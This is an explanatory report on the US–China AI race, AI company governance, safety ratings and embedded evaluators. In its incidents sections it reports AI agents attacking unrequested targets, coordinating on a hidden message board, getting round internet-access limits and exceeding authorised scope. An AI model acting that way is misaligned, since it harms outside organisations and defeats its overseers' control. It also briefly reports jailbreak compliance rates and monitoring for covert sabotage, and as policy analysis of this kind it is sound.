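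The formula gives both leaders the same r, though a reckless leader would be more dangerous than a careful one. It also assumes that A's leadership is good, but a leader that entrenched itself might be worth much less than 1. Its most important omission is how backing changes r. If backing lowered the risk from 10% to 8%, it would be worthwhile even if A and B were equally good.

How much haste adds to the risk r depends on how hard it is to align AI. If alignment is easy, even a hurried company will manage it, and speed adds little risk. If alignment is hard but possible with enough time, every lost month might matter. If it is so hard that no realistic delay would help, it makes no difference who leads, and the only safe choice is not to build the system.

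Karnofsky's Cold Takes post cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents saw less than a 5% chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future, and others saw more than a 95% chance. The survey is old, and AI has changed a lot since then. But two people who disagree this much about alignment risk could agree about China, democracy and every company competing to lead, and still disagree about whether to back anyone.

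### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

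A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. When it is close to 0, nobody takes any precautions at all. With µ set at 2, the paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster:

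| | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages mean little in themselves because nobody knows the real value of µ, but the pattern is more useful. Hostility makes disaster more likely because teams will risk more to stop a rival they hate. Adding teams usually does too, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by gambling.

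More surprisingly, teams are more cautious when none of them knows where it stands. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. There are exceptions, such as when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

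This only partly weakens the case for more openness at AI companies, because the dangerous knowledge is about how capable each team is. An inspector could check a company's precautions without telling its rivals how good its next model will be. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to agree on limits. They suggest reducing the number of teams by encouraging mergers, but this would leave fewer independent companies to check whoever ran the merged one.

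When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader gives up just enough safety to make overtaking not worthwhile for the second team. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of working safely. If the enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 60%.

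In this model, being ahead makes a leader more careful, but a policy that doubled both the lead and the hostility would not change the danger. Export controls might lengthen the American lead, but the angry Chinese reaction to Amodei's September essay suggests they also worsen relations, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

In the model, every team understands the danger. A leader that thinks disaster is very unlikely may hurry no matter how far ahead it is. The model's race also ends when the first team wins, but real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from their mistakes if the early ones are survivable.

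### A careful leader and a reckless follower

The second-place country's choices matter as much as the leader's. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that can either race or pause. They put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based loosely on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Unlike the 2013 model, theirs allows the harm from losing control of AI to be greater than the benefit of winning safely.

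Both states pause if they fear losing control enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. Under some conditions, each would prefer a joint pause but races because it does not trust the other to stop. In a final case, called "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is confident of winning and afraid of catastrophe, while the follower races because it is less afraid and sees a chance to overtake. The lead then makes the leader more cautious but leads the follower to hurry, so the first superintelligence may still come from a rushed project.

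Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The result still seems plausible, since a determined follower would hope for the leader to pause.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, applies this model to Amodei's proposals. It argues that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, and that the follower will stop only when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The second claim goes too far, because computing power is part of the gap between the two states in the model, and a follower with too few chips might have no realistic chance of overtaking. But chip controls would not make the Chinese government more worried about losing control of AI, and a rival with that worry would be safer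 than one that only lacked the chips to go faster.

### Spending a lead on safety

Amodei has argued for years that a close race is the most dangerous kind. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead partly so that the leader would have time for safety. *The Bitter Struggle*, a 2026 book co-written by former White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*.

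In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He had seen little point in earlier calls for a slowdown, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He now thinks that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

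The same essay says that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because if they slowed down more, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. This is why he wants the lead to be as large as possible.

He would like a year or two of pacing, but the American lead at the end of 2026 was about six to nine months. If Chinese companies carried on at full speed, the United States would use up its lead before the first year was over. That much pacing therefore requires a longer lead, a Chinese slowdown, or some reason why Chinese companies can't keep going at the same speed without the Americans.

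ChinaTalk's article on slowing American AI suggests that a slowdown might hardly change the gap with China, because Chinese companies benefit from American progress. It compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, use methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training material once it has become cheap. Suppose this help is worth about six months of progress. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, the material Chinese companies learn from would be six months older, which could slow them by about as much.

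But keeping a model back does not slow progress inside the company. It also gives a few insiders sole access to the best systems for longer, which is one of the conditions for a seizure of power. Another option is to limit computing power, which according to the article would probably shrink the United States' lead but not eliminate it.

The argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to learn so much from American ones. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data other developers extract from its models by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese companies would also lose less when American ones slowed down. Supporters of pacing therefore can't count fully on both a longer lead and followers that depend on the leader.

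In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought thinks the American lead over China should be measured in computing power rather than months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American company could then match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security or customers. Even if the United States lost its lead of a few months, it could still run far more AI systems than China.

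This argument depends on export controls continuing to work. Parrack also considers the possibility that China pools its chips in one project while American companies cannot, which would narrow the gap between the leading projects. Parrack assumes that pacing would make AI safer. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the United States already has enough chips to recover from a modest delay, so it does not need a bigger lead before it begins to slow down.

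### How large a lead is enough?

Qian asked people in Washington, "How far ahead is far ahead?" Qian infers from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". For a year, tests had consistently shown Chinese models months behind, yet people kept describing China as about to catch up or even as winning.

According to Qian, many people who argue for getting ahead first are really worried about other Chinese strengths, such as electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power does not help an AI company that cannot get enough advanced chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and China's large internet companies have little reason to share their data, which weakens the common assumption that a surveillance state must have a data advantage. Qian fears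 that if nobody addresses these worries, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on the speed of AI development.

In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. The government still didn't feel that it had enough missiles, and it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

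It is also unclear which kind of lead matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count, how long the lead must last, and why a better model should outweigh factories, energy, engineers and allies. A lead in test scores might give the United States very little time if China were quicker to put AI to military use.

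Anthropic does give a specific target, a lead of 12 to 24 months, and expects that a lead of this size would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. But to answer Qian, someone would also have to say what American companies would do differently after reaching that target.

Nobody can calculate how large a lead is enough, because nobody knows how long the safety work will take. A government could still avoid continually raising its target by committing to use a share of whatever lead it has for that work. If it led by eight months, for instance, it could use four of them for testing and security. This rule would be crude, and hard to apply when estimates of the lead differ by several months, but it would let outsiders check whether the government was using its lead to improve safety.

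### The Manhattan trap

Some critics think that a lead large enough to allow years of safety work would itself be dangerous. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If both beliefs are true, they argue, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack to stop it.

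The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, and none of them leaves room for a safe race:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might hide how close it was. This is unlikely to work, since the project would need huge data centres, a great deal of power and many researchers, any of whom might talk.
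- China might believe that it could still win. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman add that a small lead would be decisive only if progress were very fast, and that such fast progress would leave developers the least time to work out how to control each new system.

The argument works much better against a bid for total dominance than against a moderate lead, which China has so far tolerated. In 2026, China was uneasy about being behind but not desperate, and the lead allowed only months of delay. Stretching it towards two years would give much more time for safety, but would also bring the two countries closer to the situation that Katzke and Futerman describe.

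The paper accepts that a government might still decide to race. Suppose American leaders believe that they have a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, the risk of the worst outcome is 10% if they build and 20% if they hold back. They would build, although most people elsewhere would surely rank the two outcomes differently. The paper answers that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could be confident that the other was holding back, which would lower the 20% chance that China builds one.

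### What leaders did in 2026

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In February 2026 it dropped this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*.

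The new policy follows the logic of the 2013 model, in which a leader with a close rival gives up some safety to stay in front. This is a reasonable position, because if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones carry on and it loses its influence over them. But leads among American companies have recently been short, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as a significant lead. Some people may back Anthropic because they expect it to stop when things become dangerous, but whether it does now depends on how its rivals are doing.

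In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain how the company would find this out, or why anyone should expect it to stop if it did. The promise is hard to test because it depends on the company reaching a conclusion that it has strong commercial reasons to avoid.

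According to the same essay, however, a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Amodei thinks the speedup is worth accepting because a leader has more power to spread good practices, although he says a company further back can still spread them to some extent. To thezvi, this is a reason not to insist on being first.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their work in 2026:

- In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, Axios reported. Its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test the month before. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
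- Anthropic, which had discovered less serious incidents of its own, stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It described these measures in a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
- In September OpenAI stopped most other work with its most capable models that involved the use of tools. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got round limits on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

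Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The pauses show that companies in a close race can stop, at least for a while, which is more than a simple reading of the race model would suggest.

But every pause came after something went wrong, and there is no sign that any company stopped because it had pulled further ahead. The American lead over China may have made the decisions easier, since a pause of a few weeks uses up little of a lead of six to nine months. But the lead can't have been the main cause, because it had been there all along. The August pause also didn't fix the problem, as OpenAI had its next serious incident about three weeks after restarting its largest run. If companies slow down only after an incident, their caution prevents serious harm only if the early incidents are small.

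The Trump administration has drawn the opposite conclusion from the American lead. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company had endorsed it, and Trump had called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express. Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he also called safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he argued that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, nothing else would matter.

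The administration has accepted some precautions. In September it agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a government that believes the winner takes everything will find it very hard to give up any of its lead, because it will see each month lost as a step towards total defeat. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the more the winner stands to gain, the less room there is for a stable pause.

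A leader may not relax once its rival has fallen behind, and the Manhattan Project is one example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned because he thought the reason for the work had gone. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the project continued at full speed, with the United States still at war with Japan.

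## How do the leading AI companies measure up?

On published evidence, Anthropic does slightly better on the checklist than OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But its stock market listing, planned for late November 2026, would make its founders harder to remove. Meta and xAI do worst on how easily their leaders can be removed, because each is controlled by one man. Chinese companies publish little about safety, and their executives answer to the Communist Party, which nobody can vote out. Much remains unknown because the companies decide most of what outsiders see.

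### Who can remove the chief executive?

Among the leading American AI companies, only OpenAI's board has tried to remove its chief executive. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not hold out against the employees and investors.

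In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the change, says that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security. A Foundation committee can also halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and met no resistance.

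This would be a strong check if the two boards were separate, but only Kolter serves on the Foundation's board alone. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to name a second such director by late October 2026, but had not done so as of September. It had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff.

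Anthropic's outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust elects a majority of the directors and can remove them. It cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so it would need to elect directors willing to dismiss him.

The founders also have a great deal of power. After the listing, the seven would jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose. Each founder still involved would have one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. According to another Financial Express article, each founder would have a further 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, so all seven together would have about 61%.

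The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. Daniela Amodei, the president and Dario's sister, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is using an exemption.

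On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more power over OpenAI than the Trust has over Anthropic, because the Foundation appoints every director and no founder can outvote it. But the Trust is more clearly separate from the people it is meant to check. Neither body has shown that it could remove a chief executive the staff wanted to keep.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, has no such body. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind negotiated for years over a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, can replace the division's head, Demis Hassabis. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have about half of Alphabet's votes, because their shares carry ten votes each. Neither is Alphabet's chief executive, so the person who runs the company answers to others.

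Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, can outvote all its other shareholders combined, because he has about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares. Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. Musk had 78% of SpaceX's votes, according to a 2021 filing with the American communications regulator.

Formal control matters less in China, because the Communist Party can force a company's founder to give up control, which no shareholder could do at Meta. At Alibaba, a partnership of senior managers nominates most of the directors. Liang Wenfeng owned most of DeepSeek in 2025, and several city governments have invested in Z.ai through their funds. But Jack Ma gave up control of Ant Group in January 2023, a little over two years after regulators halted its listing.

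### What do stock market listings change?

Anthropic's stock market listing would do little to make its managers more answerable to shareholders, although listings usually have that effect. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company will have five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. The founders will vote through a new company, and issuing more shares cannot dilute its 50.1% of the voting rights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

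Anthropic defends the arrangement as a way to protect its mission from investors. That is a benefit if investors would otherwise press for faster releases, but the same votes would also protect the founders if they were the ones making mistakes. Once most of the founders have left, only about a third of the directors will face election each year. This would slow both a hostile takeover and any attempt by shareholders to replace bad directors.

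Listing on a stock market forces a company to reveal more. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American market regulator, is subject to laws against misleading investors, so its statements should be more careful than those in a blog post. In it, Anthropic warns that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. But according to Mowshowitz, the filing also shows that Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down unilaterally, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI. He thinks the filing plays down the dangers and the company's willingness to bear the costs of safety.

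OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its power over directors and the safety committee its rights. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Investors can now see its accounts, but the listing has not led it to publish a full safety framework.

### What do the safety ratings measure?

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers graded the evidence, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. The table shows the overall grades and those for two areas. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people.

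| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |

The ninth company, Mistral, came last. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They said that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. They criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can discourage people from reporting problems.

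The institute also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time xAI had failed to answer since the Index began. The institute cannot verify the replies, or tell whether a company that discloses little is also doing little.

The grades are averages, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades secret, so a middling grade could mean that the reviewers agreed or that they were sharply split. Reviewers also chose how much weight to give each indicator. They saw no evidence from after 3 June, so OpenAI's C does not reflect its agents' attack on another company in July.

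The Index gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement from the institute's own campaign against superintelligence, and for answering the institute's questions. These are only two of the 37 indicators, so they probably explain little of the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's scores, but they could matter when companies' scores are close.

The larger problem is that the Index measures little that bears on entrenchment. Three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and only one concerns company structure. The institute lists concentration of power among the harms its grades do not capture well. Anthropic's B is therefore evidence that employees can report problems more safely there, but weak evidence about whether its founders would give up power.

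Other ratings measure even less of this. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 gave IBM 95 out of 100 and xAI 14. IBM is far from the frontier, and a company can be very open about a model that poses little danger. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its own rating, so the two ratings are not independent.

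### Do Chinese companies test their models for safety?

Anthropic claims in *2028* that, in 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results, and that none had published tests of whether their models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a comparison in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), while American models complied with 8%.

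The comparison matches the two numbers CAISI published in September 2025, but they describe a model from May of that year, and CAISI is an interested party. The count of three out of 13 is old and is best treated as Anthropic's own claim. Anthropic adds that an independent assessment in April 2026 found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 much less likely than American models to refuse requests about such weapons, but it gives no rates.

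The broad picture is probably right. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published full safety frameworks. The failure is most serious for Z.ai because, under the name Zhipu, it signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which required companies to publish one by February 2025. The institute's reviewers thought Chinese companies mostly left the government to deal with the gravest dangers, and one called this "complete passivity".

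Some Chinese developers are exceptions. DeepSeek published safety tests alongside a *Nature* article on R1 in September 2025. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory had tested Chinese and foreign models for several dangerous abilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons. The Index credits Z.ai for some of its safety research, and Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more about misaligned behaviour than its Chinese peers.

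Nationality doesn't reliably predict a company's score, since xAI, an American company, scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A refusal test measures whether the public can misuse a model, not whether the company or the state could. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the public may be able to misuse it even if it passes the test.

### Have the companies let evaluators in?

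Amodei promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. By October, the talks with Anthropic had become easier.

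Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Six METR employees have this access, along with company laptops and office space. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can remove some kinds of information, and METR can say publicly if it disagrees with a removal.

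Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm, for its work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic wrote in a post that an evaluator should not depend financially on the company it assesses. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to protect their partnership. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

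An earlier METR project shows what outsiders can learn with this kind of access. From mid-August to late October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to measure how much AI was speeding up research there. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

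METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

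Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this was a drawback. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. His explanation is plausible, though it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. Still, a company that only wanted to hide bad news would probably not have let METR publish its criticism of the risk report. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it does use the free model access they provide.

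OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI chose them well but gave them far less than Altman had promised:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will check whether models could secretly work against their developers. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they establish it independently.
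- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

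The assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits whom they can talk to. None of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance, but their complaint matches OpenAI's published terms. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which is probably true because the accord is less demanding.

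UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, but it is unclear how much access they have given anyone. Anthropic has come closest so far to keeping the September promise, but its embedded team is only weeks old and has not yet tested whether the company will let it publish something really damaging.

### Incidents and weakened promises

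OpenAI had several chances to prevent July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. It did not realise that its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

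Not For Private Gain, which compiled this history largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, asks whether the Foundation's safety committee knew about the earlier failures. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know. But once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disclosed the attack quickly and allowed outsiders to investigate. It had also volunteered other bad news. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed and that led it to pause internal access to a model.

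Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests dated back to April, so the company took months either to notice or to tell the public. Meta's models have also got into other organisations' systems, according to Not For Private Gain. A lack of similar reports from xAI or the Chinese companies would not count in their favour, because a company that looks less carefully or publishes less will report fewer incidents.

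Companies across the industry have weakened their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped earlier commitments to pause. CNBC reported that xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written separate safety documents to comply with California's law. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's legal version much weaker than its older framework. For instance, under the older framework, OpenAI must stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of danger, and the legal version contains no such duty. The older framework is also out of date. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025. The framework was supposed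 to specify safeguards for critical models before one existed. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the document, but before the revision was ready, it declared that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities.

thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which has shown that it will write one framework for the law and another for real use. This matters because a company can change a voluntary framework whenever it likes, while breaking the legal one can bring penalties. If only the weaker document is enforceable, outsiders should rely on that one.

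Companies have lost money or time by keeping some of their promises. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and it did lose a Pentagon contract over limits on how the military could use Claude. OpenAI also lost time to its pauses in 2026. These losses are better evidence of good intentions than any published policy, but they don't show what either company would do if keeping a promise meant losing its place at the frontier.

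### Would the models refuse their own makers?

Anthropic has the clearest published rule on illegitimate power. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. More generally, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power was gained through a fair and open process and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it.

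The rule has gaps. It applies only to generally available Claude models, and Anthropic says it trains some others for special purposes. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining by the company. That makes sense as a precaution against misaligned AI, but it means executives could retrain a model that had refused them. The rule therefore can't protect anyone from Anthropic itself unless someone else has to approve such changes.

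The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic life. It also bars models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. It has nothing as direct as Anthropic's sentence about requests from Anthropic itself. Google, Meta and xAI publish usage policies, but none has a well-known rule that its models must refuse to help its own leaders seize power.

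xAI's record shows why such a rule is needed. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. In July, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed the instructions again. Neither case was an attempt to seize power, and both came to light quickly because the effects were so obvious. But they show that one employee could change what a widely used model said, and that a model could defer to its owner without anyone admitting to have planned it.

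The censorship rules for Chinese models offer no such safeguard, since they protect the people already in power.

Outsiders can test whether a public model refuses to help plan a coup, but not easily what it would do for an executive who controls its instructions, or whether an internal version follows the same rules. The new assessments don't fill this gap. Apollo, for example, will look for models that secretly work against their developers, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive might pass because it would be doing what its most powerful developer wanted. Evaluators would also need to check who can change a model's training and whether someone else must approve the changes.

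### Who gets the strongest models, and who makes the big decisions?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This was a sensible way to let defenders prepare. Mozilla, one of those partners, fixed more security flaws in its Firefox browser that month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. But restricting the release also meant that Anthropic chose who would have one of the most powerful hacking tools in the world. METR's research confirms that Anthropic was using models internally that the public could not try.

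Chinese companies do better here because they release models quickly and openly, but Anthropic says they are starting to keep their strongest models to themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company has offered to move first, and that the proposals leave out what would trigger a pause and who would judge when it should end. An older promise in OpenAI's charter goes further, committing the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project with good values that comes close to building AGI first. The charter still formally applies, but OpenAI has not said what it would do in that situation.

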